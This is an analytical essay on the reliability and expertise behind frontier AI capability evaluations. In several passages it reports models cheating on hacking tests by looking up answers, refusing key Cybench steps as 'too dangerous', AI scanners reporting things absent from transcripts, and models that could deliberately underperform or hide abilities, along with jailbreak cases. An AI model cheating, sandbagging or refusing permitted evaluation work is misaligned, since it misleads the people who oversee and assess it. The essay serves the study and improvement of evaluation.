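In an invented example, a model solves a certain hacking task in 8% of independent attempts, and its developer has promised extra safeguards if the success rate reaches 50%. One evaluator runs the task many times and reports 8%. Another allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works, which has a 57% chance of happening (1 − 0.92^10). Neither evaluator has made a mistake, but their results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Even going from eight attempts to nine would be enough to cross it, because the chance would rise from 49% to 53%.

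The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, which may not be true of an average over many tasks. A model that always solves 8 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 92 also averages 8%, but extra attempts would not raise its score. Only the results for each task can distinguish the two cases. In the joint exercise, Model E's ten attempts included both successes and failures on 49% of the Intercode tasks, and the share for Model F was 57%, so extra attempts would make a real difference there.

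McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. Scores on most benchmarks fell when they counted only the first or last submission. Whether one correct submission among several should count depends partly on whether the user can recognize it. An attacker trying to open a file knows at once whether an attempt worked, but if a model gives a patient ten answers to a medical question and only one is right, the patient gains little without knowing which.

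Scores also depend on whether the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it was not. Testing with feedback seems the better match for hacking, where the target system provides it. The better match is less clear for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

### What happened when institutes tested the same model

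The closest thing to a comparison between laboratories comes from a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In autumn 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore still scored it at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%.

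The institutes then exchanged code and logs and reviewed the transcripts together. They traced the differences to token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the fixes, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

This episode supports both sides of the argument about standards. The causes were completely explicit, and a written specification could have fixed them in advance. But these were expert teams with an easy test and an openly available model, and they found the problem only because they could compare their code. A developer that tests its own closed model has no other team's work to compare with its own.

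The institutes considered SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, too easy for current models, but putting more effort into the prompts still gave a higher score. The institutes prompted the model differently on purpose. The UK and Singapore gave basic instructions and scored it at 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining its instructions, and got 82.7.

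A second exercise covered testing in different languages. The third, on agents, had two parts. For fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore alone ran the tests, and the other members helped to judge the transcripts in nine languages. The UK institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part, which Seah and colleagues describe above (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025), so the AI Office, which is the EU's enforcer, has some practical experience of its own.

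That exercise did not measure disagreement between laboratories, although it could have. Each institute ran a common baseline to check its set-up and then varied different settings, and the report pools the results. The pooled results show how much temperature matters, for example, but not whether Australia would have got the same score as the UK.

The network has since agreed on some principles. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members want evaluators to describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and to estimate uncertainty. What evaluators should prioritise in elicitation remains an open question.

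### A formula for disagreement between laboratories

Measurement scientists have a standard way to describe this problem, which the international standard ISO 5725 sets out for laboratories in general:

reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Reproducibility variance has a within-laboratory part, which is how much results scatter when one laboratory repeats a test, and a between-laboratory part, which is how much laboratories differ once that scatter has averaged out. Readers can use it to judge how far to trust a single result from a laboratory they know nothing about.

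Suppose scores from repeated tests in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 4. The variances, 9 and 16, add up to 25, so the reproducibility standard deviation is 5 points. If two laboratories each tested the same model once, their scores would differ by more than 14 points about one time in twenty.

If each laboratory repeats its test nine times and reports the average, the within-laboratory variance falls from 9 to 1, but the between-laboratory variance stays at 16, so the total standard deviation only drops from 5 to 4.1. Repetition makes each laboratory's own results more consistent but does very little to bring them closer to those of other laboratories. The narrow error bars in many evaluation reports cover only the within-laboratory variance.

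By a rough calculation, the three SQuAD2.0 scores in the 2024 exercise had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The US and UK institutes gave error bars of just 0.3 and 0.4 points for their own results, so nearly all the variance was between laboratories. On GSM8K, the standard deviation fell from 3.4 points to 0.9 after the institutes compared code.

These figures are not reliable estimates for frontier evaluation. The institutes deliberately differed on SQuAD2.0, and neither test concerns a dangerous ability. Three laboratories are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. Under the usual assumptions, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. With eight laboratories, the range would narrow to between two thirds of the estimate and twice the estimate.

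A proper study would need at least that many laboratories with equal access to the same model, including a version that doesn't refuse requests. Each would receive the same written instructions and tasks that the model could not have seen in training. The laboratories would do their own elicitation and submit their results before talking to each other. Each would also repeat the whole process with different staff, because rerunning a finished script measures the randomness in the model's outputs but not the effect of the evaluator's skill.

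The organisers could then run the study twice, once with instructions in the style of a process standard and once with a detailed method. If the detailed method made the laboratories' results much more similar, that would be strong evidence that committees can write down what matters. The laboratories might also agree on a score that is too low, so the organisers would need some teams with far more time and money to show what the others had missed. Finding eight qualified teams may be the hardest part, since few organisations have the staff and access.

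### Errors that show up only in the logs

Nobody would have noticed the Singapore team's parsing error without reading the transcripts. People who read evaluation logs often seem to find that a score doesn't mean what it appears to.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for reading logs. Its authors come from the UK and US institutes, METR and several other organisations. Analysts first define a purpose and look at raw transcripts, then build an automated scanner, check it against human judgement and analyse what it finds.

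Their worked example is a Cybench evaluation that ran each of the 40 tasks ten times. The score was lower than they expected, so they read some of the failed runs. In several, the agent had declined to carry out a key step because it was "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The scoring software had recorded these refusals as failures. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only a few of them because models refuse in many ways, so the team had another language model sort the transcripts into four grades of refusal.

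The investigation began because someone thought the score looked too low. A standard can require evaluators to read logs, but it can't easily give them the experience to recognize a suspicious score. Dubois and colleagues note that much of the knowledge about log analysis is still in blog posts and internal reports, though their own paper shows that at least some of it can be written down clearly.

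Faulty test environments also make models look weaker than they are. In the joint exercise, a search of the Intercode logs found signs of technical problems in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Another task needed a download that worked in an ordinary browser but not on the test machine. Agents could still solve most of the affected tasks another way, so these percentages overstate the effect on scores.

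Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected similar cases from many evaluators. A scoring bug in one of METR's test suites led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overly strict marking on another benchmark lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. In their own study of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly half how often agents got a task right five times in a row.

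Evaluators can also find inflated scores by reading logs. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. NIST, which houses CAISI, counts as cheating any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule. On Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up the answer online in three cases and o3 in one. It found no cases for the other models it checked, so the effect on the Cybench scores was small.

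More recent models seem to do this more often, but the newer figures come from different tests and may use different definitions, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's figures for hacking tests, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link with capability and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers had trained them.

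CAISI points out that spot checks are unlikely to catch rare behaviour. Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators rely on AI scanners. Dubois and colleagues found that these scanners sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, or report things that are not in the transcript. They recommend checking a sample by hand, including runs that the scanner did not flag.

Logs are therefore more useful to outsiders than scores. A regulator with no special skill in elicitation can use them to find many errors that can't be detected from the final score alone, such as a refusal, a missing file or a copied answer.

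### Whether a test can show that a model lacks an ability

Even when the logs are perfect, a model may have failed a test only because elicitation was weak. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been good enough, so evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound.

The argument is hard to dispute logically, and the experiments support it. The GPT-4 Turbo result rose from 5% to 100%. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, all ten models tested on AISI's set of hacking puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

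Engineers certify bridges for a stated load even though no test can prove that failure is impossible. A safety decision about an AI model may likewise need only a limited claim, such as that criminals with public access and $10,000 could not use the model to break into a certain type of network. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument for misuse. They argue that evaluators need only be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and that evaluators can have advantages such as fine-tuning and access to models without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access.

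They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. It fails if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, because attackers can then do whatever the evaluators did. It is also hard to meet when the attacker is a state with its own specialists. It does not cover a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit, or deliberately do badly on the test.

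Even against ordinary criminals, a bounded claim takes a lot of testing. Suppose a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a criminal who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the criminal's chance was below 5%, the evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row. At AISI's average of $10 per run, that would cost $58,000 for a single task. A large developer could afford this for a few critical tasks but would be unlikely to pay for hundreds. The result would also hold only for the set-up tested.

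AISI is trying a cheaper approach. It wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model begins to solve harder tasks when it gets more computing power. Once extra computing power no longer has this effect, the evaluator has some reason to think that adding more would not help. But the HealthBench result shows that a score can stay flat when one part of the test setup changes and rise steeply when another does. The check would therefore be more convincing if it also covered extra attempts and at least one different scaffold.

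A bounded claim also goes out of date. As tokens get cheaper, the same $10,000 buys more and longer attempts, and someone may publish a better scaffold. An honest claim would therefore specify the attacker, their access and their budget, and when the developer must test again.

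## Surveys and counts of who holds the expertise and what they publish

When a model fails a test, how convincing the result is depends on who ran the test, so it matters how many people can do this work and who employs them. Evaluators also need access to the models, computing power and knowledge of how real attackers work, some of which is classified. An organisation can have plenty of one of these and little of another.

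### Staff and budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the largest government bodies in the field. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the government's backing at £360 million, which is probably a total over several years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

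CAISI, the US counterpart, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has far less money than the UK institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for this year, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says the UK institute has almost six times as much. The two ratios are consistent, since the UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million at recent exchange rates, which is 8.8 times the smaller figure and 5.9 times the larger.

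| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | about $15 million, including a loan |
| Staff | more than 100 technical staff | less than a third of the UK total |
| Reported testing | more than 30 models by December 2025 | more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026 |
| Access before release | by voluntary agreement | by voluntary agreement |

The UK testing figure comes from MLex (2025) and the US one from ExecutiveGov. These figures don't show that the Americans do more work with a third of the people, because an institute can evaluate the same model several times, and an "evaluation" could be an afternoon of benchmark questions or a month of simulated attacks.

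The US centre may grow. IFP, a think tank, argues that $15 million is too little for the tasks the government has given the centre. One bill in Congress would raise its funding to $20 million, and another draft would authorise $100 million, though in Transformer's view the larger proposal has little chance in this Congress.

These figures leave out the developers' own teams, which have the fullest access to frontier models. Institutes publish their budgets because they spend public money, but companies have no similar duty to reveal how many evaluators they employ, so their teams are the hardest to count.

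Many of the people in government used to work for those companies. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, led work on model alignment at OpenAI. In April 2026 the centre chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its leader, and the White House removed him four days later.

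The number of organisations is a poor guide to the number of independent sources of know-how, because a developer and the institute that tests it may have learned from the same few people. But a government that hires an experienced evaluator also gains that person's tacit knowledge, which is a reason for optimism.

Experts in frontier AI evaluation are expensive to hire. The New York Times reports that AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A standards committee that doesn't pay its experts has to recruit from the same pool.

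### Access to models

A large staff does not guarantee access to models. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing while Anthropic withheld it from the public, but the institute cannot compel companies to share anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's way of working depends on the goodwill of frontier developers and has come under threat.

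The much smaller US centre gets access that most published experiments lack. According to ExecutiveGov, developers often give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements cover testing before and after release.

It is less clear how much either body knows about how the models were made. AISI says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies explain their safeguards and testing plans but not their training data. Evaluators who don't know the training data can't easily tell whether it included the test.

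Governments have tended to put technical skill and legal authority in different institutions. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models, a legal power that the UK and US institutes lack. But its only known practical experience is taking part in one joint hacking exercise, so its right to test models may be stronger than its ability to test them. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* lists the absence of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan.

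That separation can make expertise irrelevant to a decision. When the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days earlier. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended mostly on rivalries among the president's advisers.

### Classified knowledge and computing power

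To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to know what real attackers struggle with. Much of that knowledge is in intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. AISI recruits partly from the intelligence services, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

The US centre is further removed from classified information. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government bodies concerned with AI and national security, and its agreements with companies support testing in classified environments, according to CDO Magazine.

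A developer may be the best in the world at getting a model to reveal what it knows about pathogens but a poor judge of how much this would help a weapons programme. A specialist who could judge that may never have built an AI agent. A good biological evaluation needs both kinds of knowledge, but some of it is classified, so a committee drawn from 34 countries could not discuss all of it freely.

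Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, but most tests need far less. A long hacking attempt costs the institute about $10 on average, so running 200 tasks ten times each would cost about $20,000, which even the US centre could afford many times a year.

Longer tasks cost more. At the same rate, an attempt that used 5 billion tokens would cost at least $1,000, and repeating it often enough for a reliable estimate would be expensive. Even so, an organization with money can buy computing power much faster than it can acquire experienced staff or privileged access.

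### Signs that the expertise is spreading

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI, often with British help. Leung visited the Australian government in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. If all these bodies were testing frontier models seriously, it would be much harder to call the expertise concentrated.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, and in verification and compliance. An assessment based on public information would miss any capacity that a government keeps secret, and it measures formal arrangements more easily than competence. Still, the finding is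 consistent with the idea that governments can found an institute in a year but need longer to staff it.

Open software is stronger evidence against concentration. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, for anyone to use, and safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools. A university group can now start with working software for agents, logging and scoring instead of building it all itself. AISI also publishes some of its studies in sensitive areas such as biology, including two on 26 October 2026.

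One of those studies tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. The same question applies to evaluation software. If an agent can rebuild a tool from a description, the written parts of a method become easy to copy, even without the original code. This would not help anyone copy judgement that nobody has written down, but it could make the remaining secrets less valuable.

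Outsiders have also shown skill at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) observes that users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of its release, even though the developers had presumably tested for this. Academics in Italy later used poetry to get bomb-related instructions from a model. These results would be surprising if only a few laboratories had the relevant know-how.

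Jailbreaking is unusually open to outsiders. Anyone can try it on a public model, thousands of people do, and a success is easy to recognise. These advantages don't help someone who wants to show that a model lacks an ability. Jailbreaking is also getting harder. MLex reports that by December 2025 it took AISI's testers 40 times longer than it once had, although they had still broken through the safeguards of every model they tested. AISI's specialists later needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and an amateur might not have the patience or tools to do the same.

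### What developers promise in public

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies with evaluation expertise published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, with a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

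The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get by copying the practices of the highest-scoring company on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Evaluation falls within the last row, which has the lowest ceiling. If a committee compiled the industry's best public commitments, the result would earn most of the available marks for governance but less than two fifths of those for risk analysis and evaluation.

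The study suggests that governance can borrow from older industries, while analyzing AI risks may depend on practices that people are still developing. Alternatively, companies may have better practices that they leave out of public documents. The researchers graded the documents and did not observe the work, so the scores don't show which explanation is right. They acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

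The criteria also come from a risk management framework that shares an author with the study and draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A low score therefore partly reflects how far a company departs from that framework's approach. This matters less when comparing rows, because the same approach shaped all of them.

Some of the gaps are in definitions and commitments, which have little to do with secret techniques. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most also kept discretion over major decisions, for example by saying they "may consider" pausing development. Companies weakened several frameworks when they revised them, and without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a weakening of commitments.

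A company could fix all of this without revealing any prompts, by stating what probability of a serious accident it considers tolerable, naming the person who can stop a release, and publishing a list of changes with each new version. These are suitable subjects for a process standard, and the low scores suggest that one would require much more than companies now promise voluntarily.

### What a reader learns from a system card

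A framework describes how a developer plans to act. The main public source of evidence about a particular model is its system card, in which the developer describes the tests it ran and the results.

The card for o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, shows how little a rating can convey. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for its potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also for persuasion. OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Apollo Research pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI had verified the rating.

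Apollo had contributed its own tests to the system card but found it hard to draw clear conclusions from the results or turn them into concrete recommendations. It gave three reasons: thresholds for dangerous abilities were still immature, the evidence might be too thin to show whether a model had crossed one, and the evaluators might not have brought out everything the model could do. A reader who sees only a summary in a system card has even less information than Apollo had.

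Transformer notes that two newer cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AISI and none found by the US's CAISI. It takes this as a sign that AISI has been more adept at such work, which is plausible given the difference in funding. But CAISI may have tested for something else, or passed its findings on through classified channels, so their absence from the cards doesn't prove that it is less adept.

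### Reasons for withholding, and their cost

The fullest official guide to what evaluators should disclose comes from Canada's innovation ministry, as part of a series by the international network of government institutes. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* starts from transparency as the default and asks evaluators to report at least:

- why they ran the test and what kind of use it represents
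- what they measured and how
- which version of the model they tested, with its settings
- how uncertain the result is and where it may not apply
- any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer

To illustrate uncertainty, it describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores one could expect with other questions of the same kind, runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87 is therefore not clearly better. (If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers one by one would give a sharper test.)

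This interval reflects the choice of questions, not differences between evaluators like those on the SQuAD2.0 reading test in 2024. ISED advises reporting prompts and settings, which would help explain such differences. It does not specifically ask for the number of set-ups the evaluators tried or the time they spent, which readers most need to know when a model has failed.

ISED says evaluators should withhold three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous content, details of adversarial testing that could help an attacker, and test questions that could end up in training data. ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold most of a test, since a developer could also generate practice material from any part they publish.

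It proposes "selective disclosure", in which the public gets enough information to understand a result, perhaps with invented examples and an account of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, can see more sensitive material under controls. Developers receive the detailed findings they need to fix their models.

Under this scheme, a European standards committee would mostly have to work from the public version, because it includes employees of competing companies and sends its drafts out for comment. The policy makes sense for safety, but it would leave the committee with the least information unless a trusted body saw the non-public material and vouched for it.

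ISED's list of reasons for withholding details does not include commercial secrecy. Outsiders can therefore question a refusal to disclose a detail that would neither help an attacker nor spoil a future test, and the evaluator has to explain why it should stay private. Keeping secret the amount of staff time spent on elicitation, for instance, seems hard to justify on safety grounds.

Keeping a test secret also makes its flaws harder to find. SWE-bench, a test built from 2,294 real software problems, became a common measure of programming ability. Apollo recounts that a significant number of the problems later turned out to be underspecified or impossible to solve, so published scores had been misleading. Skilled software engineers had to check the problems by hand to produce a corrected version. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench because it was public. A private test of weapons knowledge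 may contain just as many mistakes, but far fewer people can notice them.

The New York Times reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. AISI has tested models since November 2023 but did not release its first public analysis of the trends it had observed, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, until two years later. Some of that delay may reflect the time needed to collect enough results.

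Another qualified body could check the private work. ISED considers the members of the institutes' network well suited to holding secret test sets, and they have already found mistakes by exchanging code. The institutes' own network recommends them for this role, which serves their interests, but few other candidates have both the skill and the security arrangements.

### The secret US testing framework

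The US provides the clearest recent case of a government withholding its approach. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, and his administration then wrote a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

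In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. The government released 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

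The government then refused to produce the key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that it had done so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that accompanied the refusal, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

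- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, identifying "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relied on a law about sharing cybersecurity information and on exemptions for confidential business information, presidential communications and legal advice. No court seems to have ruled on these arguments by early November.

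This episode is good evidence that a government can hide the rules it uses to review frontier models, but much weaker evidence of hidden testing skill. A complete method for biological or hacking evaluations would be unlikely to fit on seven pages, and the withheld messages apparently concern which customers get early access. The framework may well describe a procedure that a committee could write without a laboratory. Keeping it secret would then be a political choice that has little to do with whether the knowledge can be written down.

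Losing the US centre's own reports affects other evaluators more directly. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials that month about the reported order, and the senator called for publication to resume.

However, the centre has still published some work. NIST lists later work on Chinese open-weight models, including one released in August 2026, and joint work with the UK institute. The restriction therefore seems to apply mainly to findings about American models, the ones European regulators most need to understand.

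Political control could also make future publications less predictable. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. According to Computer Weekly, the UK government has also brought its institute, AISI, closer to the prime minister by moving it into a new central office, but AISI was still publishing regularly in October.

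A European standard that relied on American or British methods would depend on decisions the EU does not control. Either government could stop publishing updates to its methods after the committee had built its requirements around them.

### Know-how that nobody has yet

A search for hidden expertise may not turn up the answers, because it is possible that nobody has them yet. Apollo describes a possible "evals gap", in which the evaluations needed for rigorous statements about safety outpace the ones that exist, in both number and quality. More capable models can do more things, so there is more to test, and each test takes longer to build because the tasks are more complex.

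Apollo reported that developers, government institutes, academics and other evaluators agreed that existing tests covered few of the possible threats in any area and worked only as spot checks. It based this on conversations, not a systematic survey, and it stood to gain from the increased funding it called for because it is a company that builds evaluations. Apollo's article is two years old, and the field has grown a lot since.

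Apollo's point about elicitation has held up better. Like Barnett and Thiergart, Apollo saw no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried", and the government institutes still have not agreed on priorities for elicitation. If the best evaluators cannot measure their own thoroughness, a company could share all its files with JTC 21 and still not give it a reliable method.

Counts of staff and published pages are a poor measure of skill, because a team of 100 may share the same blind spot and a long report may carefully document a weak search for a model's abilities. Testing whether evaluators can find abilities deliberately hidden in a model would be a better way to compare teams, and small teams might do surprisingly well.

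The number of models tested is no better a measure, because it mainly reflects the work of running evaluations. Apollo estimated that running an evaluation can take as little as 10% of the total effort, with most of the work going into designing the test and making sure it measures the right thing.

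## What the written guidance contains and leaves out

If skill in frontier evaluation is hard to write down, guidance from people who have it should be vague where that skill matters most. METR, several government institutes, the developers' industry body and the experts behind the EU's Code of Practice have all published guidance since 2024, so anyone can check whether it is.

### Who wrote it, and from what experience

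METR (2024) published the first guidance, an example protocol for testing how well models can act on their own, meant for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. Its companion guidelines on elicitation (METR, 2024) drew on its staff's experience of which failures went away with more work. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

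The UK AI Security Institute wrote its elicitation protocol for its own researchers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how a team spent two months standardising elicitation across the institute, because methods were inconsistent and carried over poorly from one model or task to another. The team produced a checklist of good practice.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) mainly describes what the Forum's member companies do, without attributing any method to a particular company. It followed the Forum's shorter brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, for which the Forum interviewed safety experts at those companies and held workshops with them. According to the brief, researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on.

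The Code's chapter on safety and security, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), came out three months after the Forum's report. It is mostly a list of duties, with an appendix on evaluation. Independent experts chaired the working groups that drafted it. The European Commission notes that the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

In the US, CAISI wrote NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks that NIST published in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a product of CAISI's work with leading US companies on testing frontier models. Written mainly for technical staff, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST asked for comments, including on which of the practices already existed and which were only emerging. Princeton University's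 *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on how reliably agents perform, so at least some useful knowledge came from outside the institutes and developers.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is the most recent of the six documents. It builds on the NIST draft and mostly refers readers to that draft and the UK institute's articles for detail. Because some of the six documents share sources, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

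### Comparing a new model with an old one

The Forum describes three common kinds of assessment. The one that requires the fewest resources is a relative assessment, in which the developer compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology, the developer infers that it adds no new biological risk.

If that doesn't settle the matter, the developer can run a bottleneck assessment. Experts name a skill that novices lack and would need to build a weapon, such as laboratory technique, and evaluators test whether the model can make up for it. When no bottleneck is left, the developer can run a threat simulation, in which novices work through simulated versions of the main steps of an attack. Only some have the model, and the difference in success rates between those with it and those without it measures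 how much the model helps.

Relative assessments are the easiest to turn into a rule, and the Code already has one. A provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark (within a negligible margin of error), and no known difference in design or safeguards would raise the risk. A regulator could check the scores without experience in elicitation.

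This rule assumes that the evaluators drew out the new model's capabilities as fully as the old one's, but the best testing procedure can change from one generation to the next. The rule is also of little use at the frontier, where a developer usually releases a model because it outperforms the previous one.

The other two assessments depend on what experts believe real attackers lack, which is much harder to put in a rule. The Forum gives examples and design advice, but it also accepts that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid", so it would be hard for a developer to violate the guidance.

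### Knowing when to stop

After every failed test, an evaluator has to decide whether to keep working on the elicitation or accept the failure. METR's guidelines turn this decision into a procedure. Evaluators start with basic fine-tuning and give the model a command line, room to reason step by step and a way to handle long tasks. They then run it on practice tasks, read the failures and sort them:

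- A spurious failure has nothing to do with underlying ability, and one fix works for nearly every task. For example, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical idea.
- A tradeoff is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, while one that hurries may make more mistakes.

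Evaluators must address all spurious failures, even those that first appear in the final test. They can stop working on other failures once they have addressed every major type, or once they have addressed the five biggest causes and new ones keep appearing.

METR has partly written down a judgement that looks tacit. An evaluator who reads a transcript and senses that the model nearly succeeded may have noticed a spurious failure, and METR lists signs that help other people recognise many of these. The signs include mistakes that any attentive reader could spot without special knowledge of the task, and mistakes that recur in the same direction, such as always assuming that tasks are easier than they are. A third party can then read the transcripts and check whether the evaluators had a valid reason for each failure they left in the score.

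The word "obvious" makes the guidelines depend on the evaluator's skill, because a better evaluator sees more fixes. METR's examples of real failures include cases where the right tool exists in principle but would take a lot of work to find or build. Two teams could follow the guidelines faithfully and still stop at different scores.

METR has partial remedies for this. Evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to improve it. METR also suggests a form of the hidden-ability test, in which evaluators try the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model that shows the ability only when given a password.

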